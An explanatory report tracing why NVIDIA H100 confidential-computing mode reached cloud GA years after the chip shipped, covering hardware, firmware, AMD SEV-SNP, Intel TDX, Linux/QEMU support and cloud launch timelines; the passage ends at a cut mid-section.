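# The delay between confidential GPU hardware and usable cloud services

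## What a confidential GPU virtual machine needs, and what counts as available

Confidential computing uses hardware to protect data from a machine's operator and host software while the machine is processing it. Encryption has long protected data on disks and networks, but programs have to decrypt data before they can work on it, which leaves it readable in memory during processing. The industry's usual definition, from the Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2023), requires the work to take place in a hardware-based trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area for protected code and data. Outsiders must also be able to check that environment through attestation, signed evidence of the hardware, firmware and software running there.

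AMD and Intel processors had such features years before any GPU did. GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in modern AI, gained them with NVIDIA's H100, which reached the market in late 2022 according to Edgeless Systems' *Nvidia Hopper H100*. Microsoft's Azure was the first to offer the H100's confidential mode as a finished cloud product, in September 2024, and Google Cloud followed in July 2025. By then ordinary H100 machines had long been on sale. The chip was one of about eight parts that had to work together, and NVIDIA did not make all of the others.

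### Who can read a rented server's memory

A cloud provider uses host software called a hypervisor to divide a physical server into virtual machines and run them. On an ordinary server, the hypervisor, the host operating system and the provider's administrative tools can all read all of the virtual machines' memory. Jang's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* explains that system administrators, cloud employees and any attacker who breaks into one of these programs can therefore read or alter a customer's data while it is in use.

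In a confidential virtual machine (CVM), the processor encrypts the machine's memory and isolates it from everything else on the server. The hypervisor can still start and stop the CVM but cannot read the data in its memory.

Designers of these systems assume a strong attacker. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), a security analysis of the H100 by IBM Research and Ohio State University, describes an attacker who controls the host's boot firmware, operating system and hypervisor. This attacker can also tap the connection between processor and GPU, load different firmware onto the GPU, or detach it and give it to another virtual machine. The operator can still switch the server off, and there is no guarantee of safety against a laboratory that opens the chip package and probes its wiring. The hardware also doesn't protect customers from vulnerabilities in their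 own software. The CVM holds all the sensitive code and data and has full rights to configure the GPU, so an intruder who gets into the CVM also defeats the GPU's protection.

### Why a model developer wants it

The most valuable secret on many AI servers is the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine what the model can do. The largest models have hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights. Someone who copies them can run the model without its owner's restrictions or retrain it for other purposes, for a tiny fraction of what the original training cost.

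Developers nonetheless have to put the weights on other companies' machines. Jang notes that by November 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had partnerships with Amazon, Google and Microsoft and ran its models on three makers' chips. The weights are then only as safe as the least secure chip or data centre that holds them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains that running a model requires full access to its weights, inputs and outputs, and that techniques for keeping them encrypted during computation are not yet practical for models of this size.

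Such a server involves the model's owner, the user who sends in data, and the provider who runs the hardware, and each would prefer not to have to trust the other two. Anthropic gives the security of model weights as one of its two main reasons for working on the technology. That security matters most where the developer has least control over the building and the staff, and NVIDIA now markets confidential computing to developers who want to deploy their models in other companies' clouds and on customers' premises.

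To get the weights to the GPU, the developer first encrypts them and copies them to the cloud. A CVM then starts up and sends a key server its attestation evidence and a new public key. If the evidence passes the key server's checks, the server encrypts the weights' decryption key so that only this CVM can recover it. The CVM uses that key to decrypt the weights in protected memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if the cloud provider hosts the key server, an intruder who takes over the developer's cloud account could rewrite the access rules and decrypt the weights without touching the CVM.

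How well this protects a developer depends on the adversary. In 2024 the American research institute RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which sets out five security levels and strongly recommends confidential computing for the top two, which are meant to withstand state-backed theft. At those levels RAND also asks for protection against physical attacks, and Jang reports that RAND found this protection missing from GPUs of the H100's generation. An H100 in confidential mode therefore protects well against a curious administrator or a compromised hypervisor, but incompletely against an intelligence service with access to the building.

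### The layers, from the bottom up

A confidential GPU virtual machine has to protect both the main processor and the GPU. Attaching a protected GPU to an ordinary server is not enough, because a program on the main processor loads the model, prepares the user's text and sends work to the GPU. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) points out that this program therefore handles the readable text and the weights too. Protecting only the processor is not enough either. A disk or a network card can carry encrypted data without decrypting it, but a GPU needs readable data in its own memory to compute.

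A confidential GPU VM therefore joins two protected areas, one on the processor and one on the GPU. The hypervisor gives the CVM direct use of a physical GPU, an arrangement known as passthrough, and everything that travels between the two crosses the untrusted connection in encrypted form. That takes the following layers:

1. The GPU itself, which NVIDIA designs. The H100 has a unique secret key burned into the chip, circuits that encrypt data on its way out, and barriers that keep the host out of its memory. No update can add such circuits to a chip that has already left the factory.

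2. GPU firmware, the low-level programs that run on small control processors inside the GPU. NVIDIA writes and signs this code, which starts the GPU securely, puts it into confidential mode and produces its attestation report.

3. A processor with a TEE, from AMD or Intel. AMD's technology for CVMs is SEV-SNP and Intel's is TDX; both encrypt a virtual machine's memory and keep the host out of it.

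4. The host kernel and hypervisor, which create the CVM and pass the GPU through to it. Microsoft supplies its own hypervisor, Hyper-V, while many other providers use KVM, which is part of Linux and has contributors from many companies.

5. The guest system, meaning the operating system inside the CVM. Canonical (the publisher of Ubuntu), Red Hat and others have to adapt it so that it keeps private memory apart from the memory it shares with devices.

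6. The GPU driver, which NVIDIA supplies and the customer runs inside the guest. It sets up the encrypted session with the GPU, and lets most existing GPU programs run without changes.

7. An attestation service, which compares the signed evidence with the values its maker expects. NVIDIA runs one for its GPUs, and clouds such as Azure and Google Cloud have their own for the CVM.

8. The cloud product: a machine type that a customer can order, with a price, a list of regions, system images, updates and support. Only the cloud provider can supply this.

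NVIDIA largely controlled four of these layers. Besides designing the silicon, it had to write new secure firmware and microcode, build confidential paths into its driver and set up a way to verify attestation reports before the H100's confidential mode would work. The remaining layers depended on others. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025) lists two host requirements, a processor with a TEE and a hypervisor that supports confidential computing, and the GPU's confidential mode is unusable without them.

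A layer can also be ready for one combination of parts but not for another. In 2025, a year after NVIDIA declared its software ready for production, Ubuntu's *Run Confidential AI Workloads on NVIDIA® H100 Tensor Core GPU* still presented H100 passthrough with Intel TDX as a technology preview. The date would have been different for a customer with AMD processors or another hypervisor. Calling "the kernel" or "the hypervisor" ready therefore means little without naming the processor and GPU used with it.

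### Eight meanings of "available"

Chip makers, software teams and cloud providers all use the word "available", usually for different events. The table lists the main events in their typical order, though they can overlap or happen in a different order.

| Milestone | What has happened | What a customer with secret weights can do |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | The maker has described the chip and its features | Plan |
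| Volume shipment | Buyers receive the chip in quantity | Own the hardware, perhaps without software for its confidential mode |
| Ordinary cloud rental | A cloud rents out the chip with the confidential mode off | Run the model, if the operator is trustworthy |
| Vendor early access | The chip maker releases trial software | Experiment with stand-in data |
| Vendor general availability (GA) | The chip maker supports its software for production | Build a confidential server, if every other layer is ready |
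| Cloud private preview | A cloud invites selected customers to test | Test, with an invitation |
| Cloud public preview | A cloud opens the test to all customers | Test |
| Cloud GA | A cloud supports the product for production | Deploy the real weights |

The step from early access to GA matters in practice. NVIDIA opened early access for the H100's confidential mode in July 2023. The accompanying white paper, *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), warned that early-access releases might not support everything it claimed, and advised developers to use them for "representative data and code only". A company could learn a lot from such a release but could not sensibly entrust a model to it.

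NVIDIA's April 2024 announcement of general availability said that the release covered only one GPU passed through to one virtual machine, but large models need several GPUs working together. People also use release terms loosely. For example, the same announcement describes the 2023 release as a "private preview for early access", although "private preview" and "early access" mean different things at a cloud provider.

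Cloud providers' definitions are stricter. Microsoft's *Infrastructure Lifecycle FAQ* describes a private preview as open by invitation only and a public preview as open to Azure customers in general. Neither is meant for production unless Microsoft states otherwise, and neither normally comes with a service-level agreement, the contractual promise about uptime. General availability (GA) brings that agreement and full support, but Microsoft can still restrict a GA product by region or capacity if it announces the restriction.

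Google Cloud makes the same distinction between testing and production, and says its Preview stage lasts about six months on average. In October 2020 it replaced its four stages (early access, alpha, beta and GA) with two, Preview and GA (Google Cloud, *And then there were two*, 2020). A "beta" in an older Google document can therefore mean much the same as a "Preview" in a newer one.

Specialists also run into this problem. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems*, a survey that appeared in August 2024, describes the H100's confidential mode as available only to select users, with NVIDIA's libraries still under development. NVIDIA had made the mode generally available four months earlier, so the description of the libraries was out of date. But "select users" was a fair description of cloud access, because Azure's production launch was still a month away.

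### Why the last layer sets the date

An invented case shows how the layers combine. Suppose a new chip ships in month 0. Its driver is ready in month 6, the host kernel in month 14 and the attestation service in month 18, and a cloud then needs four months to put everything together and test it. The product launches in month 22. In general, if the layers are ready in months t₁, t₂, …, tₙ and integration takes c months, then

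launch month = max(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ) + c

If the driver team worked twice as fast and finished in month 3, the launch would stay at month 22, because the attestation service would still be the last layer to finish. Finishing the kernel in month 8 would not help either. If the attestation team finished six months early, in month 12, the launch would move up by only four months, to month 18, because the kernel would not be ready until month 14. Each month cut from the integration work, by contrast, would bring the launch forward by a full month.

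The formula simplifies how real projects run. Engineers test against each other's unfinished versions, and a cloud can begin integration during a preview, so some of the four months may overlap with the waiting. A delay in one layer can also delay another, since a kernel team can hardly finish its GPU support without a driver to test it on. Identifying which layer was late therefore takes more than a launch date. It takes a date for each layer, all for the same milestone and hardware combination.

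The measured delay depends just as much on the chosen start and end points, which can change it by a year or more even when the dates themselves are undisputed. Azure's service reached general availability in September 2024, nearly two years after the H100 reached the market, fourteen months after NVIDIA's early access and only five months after NVIDIA's general availability. Counting to Google Cloud's general availability instead adds ten months to each figure.

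## 2022 to mid-2023: the H100 ships before its confidential mode works

NVIDIA announced the H100 on 22 March 2022. In its press release, NVIDIA (2022) listed confidential computing among six "breakthrough innovations" and called the H100 the first accelerator that could protect AI models and customer data while processing them. The company said the chip would be available in the third quarter of 2022 but gave no separate date for the software that the confidential mode needed. The first H100s reached customers in the autumn of 2022, but NVIDIA did not release the first software for their confidential mode until July 2023, and then only for trials.

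### What NVIDIA promised

NVIDIA's 2022 white paper on the H100's architecture described several ways to use confidential mode. A customer's CVM could use one whole GPU or several GPUs from the same server. A cloud could also split one GPU into as many as seven slices and give them to different customers' CVMs, a technique called Multi-Instance GPU (MIG).

Support for several GPUs mattered most to developers of large models. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at the common size of two bytes per weight, so it doesn't fit on one H100, which has 80 gigabytes of memory.

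NVIDIA also promised that existing programs would run unchanged and that the hardware would encrypt data at the full speed of PCI Express, the link between processor and GPU. On the H100, that is 64 gigabytes per second in each direction.

NVIDIA wrote the confidential computing chapter of its H100 architecture paper mostly in the present tense, as if customers could already use the features. That is normal for an architecture paper, which describes what the designers have built into the chip. But the chapter gave no dates for the software, and buyers could not tell from it which uses would come first.

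In *The Developer’s View to Secure an Application and Data on NVIDIA H100*, a talk at NVIDIA's spring 2023 developer conference, Nertney (2023) showed a roadmap that began with one GPU in one CVM, went on to several GPUs and ended with MIG.

### What was already in the chip

NVIDIA had been adding security features to its data-centre GPUs for years. According to Nertney's slides, the V100 could check that its firmware was authentic, the T4 of 2019 added encrypted firmware, and the A100 of 2020 could reject firmware versions that NVIDIA had withdrawn. These features protected the GPU against tampering. They did not keep a customer's data from the machine's operator, and for that the H100 needed new circuits:

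- **An on-die root of trust.** This part of the chip checks the GPU's firmware before it runs, and holds the chip's identity. As Nertney wrote in the July 2023 white paper, NVIDIA destroys all other copies of the chip's private key during manufacturing, so another device can't pass itself off as that GPU.

- **Measured boot.** The A100's generation already had secure boot, which lets only firmware signed by NVIDIA run. Measured boot also records which firmware and settings the GPU started with, so that a customer can check them from outside. Without that record, a GPU running an old, signed version with a known flaw would look the same as an up-to-date one.

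- **Firewalls around GPU memory.** In confidential mode they stop the host from reading the protected part of the memory or reaching most of the GPU's control registers. They also keep out other GPUs connected over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast link between GPUs. The data inside is not encrypted, which lets the GPU compute at its normal speed.

- **Copy engines that encrypt.** These circuits move data into and out of the protected memory, and they encrypt whatever leaves it. The hardware stops the GPU's other engines from writing outside the protected area unless they encrypt too.

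NVIDIA had first tried a more limited approach on the A100, in a private preview with Microsoft's Azure that kept customers' data secret but did not hide their code or prevent tampering. NVIDIA's engineers requested the features for full protection late in the H100's hardware development, but the design teams still managed to include them. If they hadn't, the circuits would have had to wait for a later chip. The H100's architecture came two years after its predecessor, so that wait could have been longer than the software delay that followed.

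### What still had to be written

Customers could not use the circuits until NVIDIA had written the firmware, driver code and attestation checks for them. The firmware has to follow a fixed sequence, which NVIDIA described when it opened early access. After the host switches on confidential mode and resets the GPU, the firmware erases whatever the last user left in the GPU's memory and registers. It then sets up the firewall, and finally opens the PCI Express link. If these steps ran in the wrong order, the host could briefly read old data or reach the memory before the firewall was up.

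The driver had to do work that an ordinary driver doesn't, such as setting up an encrypted session with the GPU and passing data and commands through a bounce buffer, an area of shared memory that holds only encrypted data. Much of this seems to have worked by spring 2023, when Nertney's slides listed fifteen of NVIDIA's programming libraries as running in confidential mode and one, cuSOLVER, as still in progress.

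Verification was less advanced. In the same slides, Nertney said NVIDIA "will" give developers an open-source program for checking the GPU's attestation reports. Without it, a tester could have turned on confidential mode but would have had no ready-made way to confirm that the GPU was genuine and properly configured.

*Protecting Sensitive Data and AI Models with Confidential Computing*, an NVIDIA blog post from shortly before a conference on 29 June 2023, named nine manufacturers, including Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Lenovo and Supermicro, whose "confidential computing–compatible" systems combined H100s with suitable AMD processors. NVIDIA described these systems as "now shipping" but the software as "to be released this summer", so a company that bought one that month had the necessary hardware but could not yet use the feature.

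NVIDIA stated in the same post that the first production version of the H100's boot firmware already supported every confidential feature. If so, the driver and verification tools, rather than the boot firmware, probably delayed the release. Some owners may still have needed a firmware update, because the July software required a minimum version.

### From full production to ordinary cloud machines

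NVIDIA also delivered the chip itself a little later than planned. On 20 September 2022, it announced that the H100 was in full production and that its partners would release the first products and services in October, according to insideHPC's *NVIDIA Hopper in Full Production* (2022). Smith (2022), in *NVIDIA*, a report for AnandTech, noted that this missed the third-quarter date NVIDIA had given at the launch. NVIDIA's own eight-GPU server, the DGX H100, would not ship until the first quarter of 2023.

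Six months later NVIDIA (2023) confirmed that the H100 "began shipping in the fall", as individual cards and on some multi-GPU boards. By then the first DGX H100 systems were on their way to customers such as the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory and the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm. October 2022 is therefore a reasonable date for when the hardware became available, though only to the earliest buyers.

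Renting an H100 took longer, especially from the largest clouds. On 21 March 2023, a year after the announcement, two smaller providers, CoreWeave and Cirrascale, had made H100s generally available. Oracle offered them in limited numbers, and Azure had announced a private preview the week before. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, promised a limited preview within weeks, and Google Cloud had said only that it planned to offer the chip.

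The three largest clouds then opened their ordinary H100 machines within about two months of one another:

- AWS (2023) made its P5 machines available on 26 July 2023, in Northern Virginia and Oregon.

- Azure's ND H100 v5 machines reached general availability on 7 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft debuts ND H100 v5 virtual machines featuring Nvidia’s most powerful GPUs* (2023). NVIDIA described them as open to customers across the United States.

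- Kim and Kleban (2023), in *Announcing A3 supercomputers with NVIDIA H100 GPUs, purpose-built for AI*, introduced Google Cloud's A3 machines on 10 May. At the end of August Google Cloud set their general availability for the following month, September.

None of these launches included the confidential mode. Azure began selling ordinary H100 machines about ten months after the first H100s shipped in October 2022. It could hardly have sold confidential ones sooner, since it had to obtain and install the same GPUs first. Roughly ten of the 23 months between the first shipments and Azure's confidential launch in September 2024 would therefore have passed anyway. The confidential launch came about thirteen months after the ordinary one. At Google Cloud, the gap between the ordinary and confidential launches was 22 months, from September 2023 to July 2025.

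### The early-access release of July 2023

NVIDIA released its first confidential-computing software for the H100 in July 2023, as part of version 12.2 Update 1 of CUDA, its software for running general programs on GPUs, and with driver version 535.86. That was sixteen months after the announcement and about nine months after the first shipments. Developers could get the tools from a public code repository, and NVIDIA also offered access through LaunchPad, its programme of hands-on labs. The accompanying white paper is dated 25 July, one day before AWS made its ordinary H100 machines available.

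Customers of the largest clouds could barely rent an H100 of any kind before the trial software for its confidential mode came out, so they had not yet waited long for that mode. The nine-month wait mainly affected companies that had bought their own servers or used a smaller provider.

But the software was only for trials. The white paper included a disclaimer about unsupported claims, and in its *nvTrust* code repository, NVIDIA advised testing "only with synthetic data and non-proprietary AI models".

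The disclaimer was warranted, because the software in the repository lacked at least one security feature that the white paper described. A single encryption key can safely protect only a limited amount of data, after which the system has to replace it. Nertney wrote in the white paper that NVIDIA's software replaces the key automatically. The early-access software had only one key per session, and NVIDIA told users to restart the virtual machine to create a new key when they reached the limit. A restart is a minor inconvenience in an experiment, but it would interrupt a commercial service that answers users' questions around the clock and require reloading the model's weights.

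The release also covered much less than the 2022 architecture paper had described. It worked only with a single H100 passed through to one virtual machine, so it supported neither models too large for one GPU nor MIG. Existing programs generally ran without changes, as NVIDIA had promised, but a few functions that give the GPU direct access to the CVM's memory could not work.

The largest difference was in speed. NVIDIA now measured transfers between the CPU and GPU at roughly 4 gigabytes per second, a sixteenth of the link's 64. At that rate, filling an H100's 80 gigabytes of memory would take about 20 seconds instead of just over one. NVIDIA attributed the limit to how fast the CPU could encrypt data, so the GPU's own encryption circuits may well have been as fast as the company had claimed. Customers would notice the slower transfers most in work that moves a lot of data for each calculation.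 A large model that stays in GPU memory and handles short pieces of text would slow down much less.

NVIDIA planned to delay general availability until it had finished tuning performance and the software had been in use long enough for security problems to surface. Early access was meant to provide some of that time. Confidential mode normally disables the GPU's performance counters, because an attacker could use them to infer what a customer's program is doing. Early access included a developer mode that turned them back on so that programmers could find out what was slowing their code.

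AMD's Milan and Genoa processors supported SEV-SNP, but Intel's TDX was still in early access and open only to selected customers. NVIDIA's example configuration called for a pre-release build of the Linux 5.19 kernel on both the host and the guest, and a development branch of QEMU, the program that works with KVM to run virtual machines. The repository included a copy of the Linux source code with NVIDIA's patches for the GPU. A developer could assemble such a server for a trial, but a cloud provider would have had to maintain the patched kernel across its machines.

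## Processors, kernels and hypervisors, 2020 to 2025

NVIDIA's trial software needed a patched Linux kernel in July 2023 because the H100's confidential mode works only with a protected virtual machine. The GPU driver runs in that machine and holds the keys to its encrypted session with the GPU. A hypervisor that could read the machine's memory could copy the keys and decrypt the session's traffic.

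AMD and Intel built that protection into their processors in different ways. The developers of Linux, QEMU and Microsoft's Hyper-V then had to rewrite parts of their software, because they had always assumed that a host could read and rearrange its guests' memory.

### AMD's table of page owners

Processors divide memory into pages, usually of 4 kilobytes. A virtual machine has its own page addresses, and the hypervisor keeps page tables that translate them into physical ones. AMD's first technology for CVMs, SEV, encrypted each machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor did not have, but the hypervisor still controlled the page tables. A malicious hypervisor could not read encrypted pages, but it could swap two of them or restore an old copy of one, and the guest would keep running with the wrong data.

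AMD designed SEV-SNP to stop such attacks. According to *CROSSLINE* (2020), a paper on weaknesses in SEV, AMD published its first description of the new technology in January 2020. SEV-SNP keeps the encryption and adds the reverse map table, a list with one entry for each physical page. An entry records which guest owns the page, at which guest address it belongs, and whether the guest has accepted it. The table works as follows:

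1. The hypervisor assigns a physical page to the guest, using a special processor instruction. The processor fills in the new entry and marks the page as not yet accepted.

2. The guest accepts the page with another instruction, PVALIDATE, which the hypervisor cannot run on its behalf.

3. Whenever software uses the page, the processor first translates the address in the normal way and then checks the result against the table. Only the owner can write to the page. If the hypervisor reads it, it gets encrypted data, as *Enabling Extended SGX Enclaves inside Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) explains.

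4. If the hypervisor puts a different page at the same guest address, the new entry starts out as not accepted. The guest's next access causes an error, so the guest notices the swap.

The hypervisor therefore keeps its own page tables but can no longer use them to deceive the guest. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to the technology, gives the size of each entry in the reverse map table as 16 bytes, so a server with one terabyte of memory needs about 4 gigabytes for the table.

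### Intel's signed module

Intel's TDX moves control of the private page tables from the hypervisor to the TDX module, a program that Intel writes and signs. The processor runs the module in a special mode, from a reserved area of memory that neither the host's software nor its devices can reach. *Intel TDX Demystified* (2023) describes how the hypervisor must call the module for each operation on a protected guest. The processor switches to the module, which checks and carries out the request, then returns control to the hypervisor.

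To create a guest, the hypervisor picks the number of an unused encryption key. The module then loads a new secret key under that number, after which only the module and the guest can read or write the memory that the key protects, according to *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026). The hypervisor supplies the guest's first program and data, and the module copies them into private memory and records a measurement of them that the customer can check later. When the guest needs the host's help, the processor switches to the module first, so the hypervisor never directly controls a running guest.

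The TDX module manages the page tables for the private half of a TDX guest's address space, and the hypervisor manages those for the shared half. Paolo Bonzini, who maintains KVM, explained when he merged the TDX code that KVM cannot conveniently look things up in the private tables, so it has to keep a mirror copy and apply every change to both. *Merge branch 'kvm-tdx-initial' into HEAD* (Bonzini, 2025) added 6,822 lines across 55 files and relied on groundwork from an earlier Linux version.

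### Memory that a GPU may not touch

A CVM cannot keep all its memory private, because it has to exchange data with the outside world. With both AMD's and Intel's technology, the guest chooses which pages to share with the host, and can change its mind while it runs. Network cards, disks and GPUs of the H100's generation can reach only the shared pages, which is where the GPU driver has to put its bounce buffer. (Newer standards such as TDISP let a device use private memory directly.)

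This arrangement complicates passthrough. A device that accesses memory directly goes through the IOMMU, a circuit that translates the device's addresses and blocks access to pages it isn't allowed to use. For an ordinary virtual machine, Linux can set up the IOMMU once for all of the guest's memory, because the pages stay where they are. In a CVM, pages move when the guest converts them between shared and private. QEMU keeps shared pages in normal host memory and private ones in a separate pool, so each conversion frees a page in one and allocates a new page in the other.

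According to the notes on a change to QEMU's source code, if a guest shares a page, makes it private and later shares it again, the guest has a new physical page at that address, but the IOMMU still points to the old one. A GPU then writes its results to a page the guest no longer uses, and the guest reads a page the GPU has not written to. QEMU's developers at first blocked passthrough for such guests.

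In July 2024, Intel engineer Qiang (2024) proposed a solution in which QEMU would report each conversion to the passthrough software, which would then update the IOMMU. Because a guest may convert a single page in the middle of a large region, QEMU has to list every 4-kilobyte page separately. A guest with 16 gigabytes of memory needs up to 4,194,304 entries, and one reviewer asked whether the method would "even scale". By June 2025 the proposal had reached its seventh version, *Enable shared device assignment* (Qiang, 2025). QEMU 10.1, released on 26 August 2025, included "initial support" for passthrough to SEV-SNP and TDX guests (QEMU, 2025).

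That was almost three years after the first H100s shipped. Earlier official releases of QEMU lacked this support, and administrators following NVIDIA's first guides had to build AMD's or Intel's own version instead.

### From the first processors to a cloud product

SEV-SNP needs at least a third-generation AMD EPYC processor (*undeSErVed trust*, 2021). That generation, code-named Milan, went on sale in early 2021. According to the Linux blog Portal Linux Ferramentas (2025), Intel first offered TDX on selected models of its Sapphire Rapids processors, released in early 2023, and then more widely on Emerald Rapids late that year. The start-up log from NVIDIA's own test server seems to confirm that only selected Sapphire Rapids models had TDX, since the processor is listed there as a "Xeon Platinum 8480CTDX", apparently a special TDX model.

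The table compares the two technologies. "Mainline" means the official version of Linux, on which Ubuntu, Red Hat and others base their own. Guest support lets Linux run inside a CVM, and host support lets KVM create one.

| Milestone | AMD SEV-SNP | Intel TDX |
|---|---|---|
| First processors | Milan, early 2021 | Selected Sapphire Rapids, early 2023; Emerald Rapids, late 2023 |
| Guest support in mainline Linux | 5.19, July 2022 | 5.19, July 2022 |
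| Google Cloud preview | January 2024 | March 2024 |
| Google Cloud GA | June 2024 | September 2024 |
| Host support in mainline Linux | 6.11, September 2024 | 6.16, July 2025 |
| QEMU can create guests | 9.1, September 2024 | 10.1, August 2025 |
| QEMU supports passthrough to them | 10.1, August 2025 | 10.1, August 2025 |

Guest support came years before host support, partly because it required less work. A guest has to accept its pages and keep private and shared memory apart, but the host has to work without capabilities that much of its code relied on. The guest code was already in mainline Linux when AMD's engineers posted their host patches for review, in a series that LWN reproduced.

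AMD kept the host code in its own copy of Linux for years while other developers reviewed it. Linux 6.9 included only the first part in March 2024, without the changes to KVM, according to Phoronix's *AMD With Upstream Linux Nears "The Ultimate Goal Of Confidential Computing"*. The KVM changes followed in July, during development of Linux 6.11. The host still could not pass the guest the certificates that go with its attestation reports, because developers were still discussing how it should do so, according to Phoronix's *Initial AMD SEV-SNP KVM Guest VM Support Merged Into Linux 6.11*. QEMU (2024) added its part in version 9.1, on 3 September.

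AMD's host support reached mainline Linux about three and a half years after its first suitable processor. Intel's took about two and a half years, but arrived later because Intel started later. Intel may also have benefited from work done during AMD's longer wait, since the two implementations share some of the new KVM code, including the separate pool for private memory.

Google Cloud opened its first CVMs for testing in July 2020 and made them generally available on 1 December. They used the older SEV on second-generation EPYC processors. In June 2022 Google made Milan processors available in the same machine family, N2D. Milan supported SEV-SNP, but customers still got only SEV. Google previewed SEV-SNP on N2D on 19 January 2024 and made it generally available on 18 June, two years after it introduced the Milan processors. It previewed TDX on its C3 machines on 28 March 2024 and made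 it generally available on 27 September.

Google's hypervisor is based on KVM, but Google launched its SEV-SNP and TDX products before mainline Linux could host them, by about three and ten months respectively. A cloud provider with enough kernel engineers can maintain its own version of the kernel. The mainline dates mattered more to smaller providers and to companies with their own servers, which depend on a Linux distributor for fixes. These dates also cannot explain all of Google's delay with the H100. Google's confidential H100 machines use TDX, and it was selling TDX machines without GPUs ten months before it sold them.

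Azure runs on Hyper-V, so Microsoft did not have to wait for Linux support on the host. Microsoft develops Hyper-V privately, so outsiders can follow its progress mainly through Azure's products. Azure made CVMs with SEV-SNP generally available in July 2022, before the first H100 reached a customer and two years before Google did the same. In April 2024 NVIDIA listed Azure's Hyper-V beside KVM as a supported hypervisor for the H100. Azure still had to add GPU passthrough, but it already had two years' experience of running SEV-SNP machines for paying customers.

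### NVIDIA's forked kernels

Other H100 owners had to follow NVIDIA's instructions for KVM. NVIDIA declared the H100's confidential mode generally available in April 2024, with support for AMD's Milan and Genoa processors and Intel's Emerald Rapids. The AMD and Intel processors needed different kernels, and both kernels were forks, meaning copies of Linux that a vendor has changed and maintains separately. NVIDIA expected to stop needing the forks soon. It wrote that Linux 6.9 "should support host and guest", but that version could not host SEV-SNP or TDX guests.

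| Date of NVIDIA's requirements | Host kernel with AMD | Host kernel with Intel |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | 5.19, forked | 6.2, forked |
| August 2025 | 6.11 or later | 6.12, forked |
| April 2026 | Ubuntu 25.04's standard kernel (6.14) or later | Ubuntu 25.10's standard kernel (6.17) |

For AMD processors, NVIDIA moved to the mainline kernel several months after Linux 6.11, when its installation guide switched to standard Ubuntu 25.04 in May 2025. For Intel processors, the August 2025 requirements in NVIDIA (2025) still listed a forked kernel, though Linux 6.16 had been released only weeks earlier. In the meantime, NVIDIA added support for Intel's Granite Rapids with the next major NVIDIA driver, r570, and later for AMD's Turin.

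The early instructions show how much work a fork could involve. For AMD servers, NVIDIA still used the pre-release 5.19 kernel from early access. *Confidential Computing Deployment Guide* (Nertney, 2023) told administrators to build this kernel from AMD's development branch, add two patches, both apparently for the IOMMU, and rebuild everything.

The Intel edition of *Confidential Computing Deployment Guide* (Nertney, 2024) involved an extra difficulty. Ubuntu 22.04's normal kernel would not start if TDX was already on in the server's settings, so the administrator had to leave TDX off, build and install the forked kernel, and only then turn TDX on. NVIDIA had tested only one version of Intel's code, labelled for the fifteenth week of 2023, and advised repeating the build command if it failed.

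A cloud provider has to keep a forked kernel secure on thousands of servers for years. By April 2024, the official Linux developers had stopped fixing both versions that NVIDIA had forked, 5.19 in October 2022 and 6.2 in May 2023. For each security hole found in Linux, the provider or its supplier had to check whether the fork had it too, adapt the fix to the older code and retest the kernel with the GPU. A provider that offered both AMD and Intel processors had to do this twice, as well as maintaining the kernel on its ordinary machines.

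The owner of a fork can also abandon it. Intel removed the public repository that NVIDIA's TDX guide relied on. Anubhav_Gupta, a user of NVIDIA's developer forum, found that the instructions led to a missing page, and NVIDIA then updated the guide. In another forum post, *Looking for archived DU-12302-001_v5.0 Confidential Computing Deployment Guide*, a user asked for a copy of the February 2025 edition, hoping it still explained how to set up an H100 with the patched Intel software.

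Distributors can spare their customers some of this delay by backporting, or copying new features into an older kernel that they already support. Red Hat backported TDX for Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9.7. According to *Backport TDX support for KVM*, Red Hat's engineers first had to bring over about thirty other patches that the TDX code depended on. They then left TDX switched off because it did not yet work with kexec, which starts a new kernel without fully restarting the machine.

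### Mainline support in 2026

By 2026 NVIDIA no longer needed a forked host kernel for either maker's processors. NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* covers the first general release of its design for running AI programs in confidential containers. It lists Ubuntu 25.10 with its default kernel for both makers' processors, but specifies "10.1 + Patches" for QEMU, so the design still needed a modified version of QEMU. The *Release Notes* for the same release describe support on OpenShift, Red Hat's container platform, as a technology preview.

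Ubuntu 25.10 is also a poor fit for a cloud service, because it is an interim version, which Canonical supports for only nine months. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for version 1.1 add Ubuntu 26.04, which Canonical supports for years. Other distributors were further behind. Oracle's instructions for using TDX with NVIDIA's newer B200 GPU specify UEK-next, a preview kernel.

Developers were still working to let a CVM guest convert a page between private and shared in place, so that QEMU would no longer have to discard one physical page and allocate another. This would remove the cause of the outdated IOMMU entries. In August 2026, a set of QEMU patches, *KVM/hostmem* (2026), laid some of the groundwork, but in-place conversion was still unfinished.

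### Firmware fixes

The processor layer needs continual repairs after launch. AMD's SEV-SNP depends on the firmware of a small security processor inside the chip, and Intel's TDX depends on the TDX module. Both are vendor code that runs below the operating system, and an out-of-date version can keep the feature from working at all. In an example from NVIDIA's guides, SEV-SNP does not start on an AMD server with firmware version 1.49 because it needs at least 1.51.

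Updating the TDX module can interrupt customers. *Deployment Guide for Confidential Computing* (Nertney, 2026) instructs administrators to copy the new module to the server's disk and then restart the server, which stops every virtual machine on it. In May 2026, Intel's engineers posted the tenth version of *Runtime TDX module update support* (2026), which would replace the module while virtual machines keep running. They hoped to get it into Linux 7.2. A first part, by Gao (2026), reached a development branch on 3 June.

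Cloud providers normally avoid such interruptions through live migration, which moves a running virtual machine to another server before maintenance starts. Live migration is harder when the host cannot read the machine's memory. Google made it generally available for some Milan machines in February 2024 and for newer C3D machines in April 2026, but in both cases only with the older SEV, not the stronger SEV-SNP.

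Google's release notes from August 2024 to August 2026 record six security problems or fixes in this layer:

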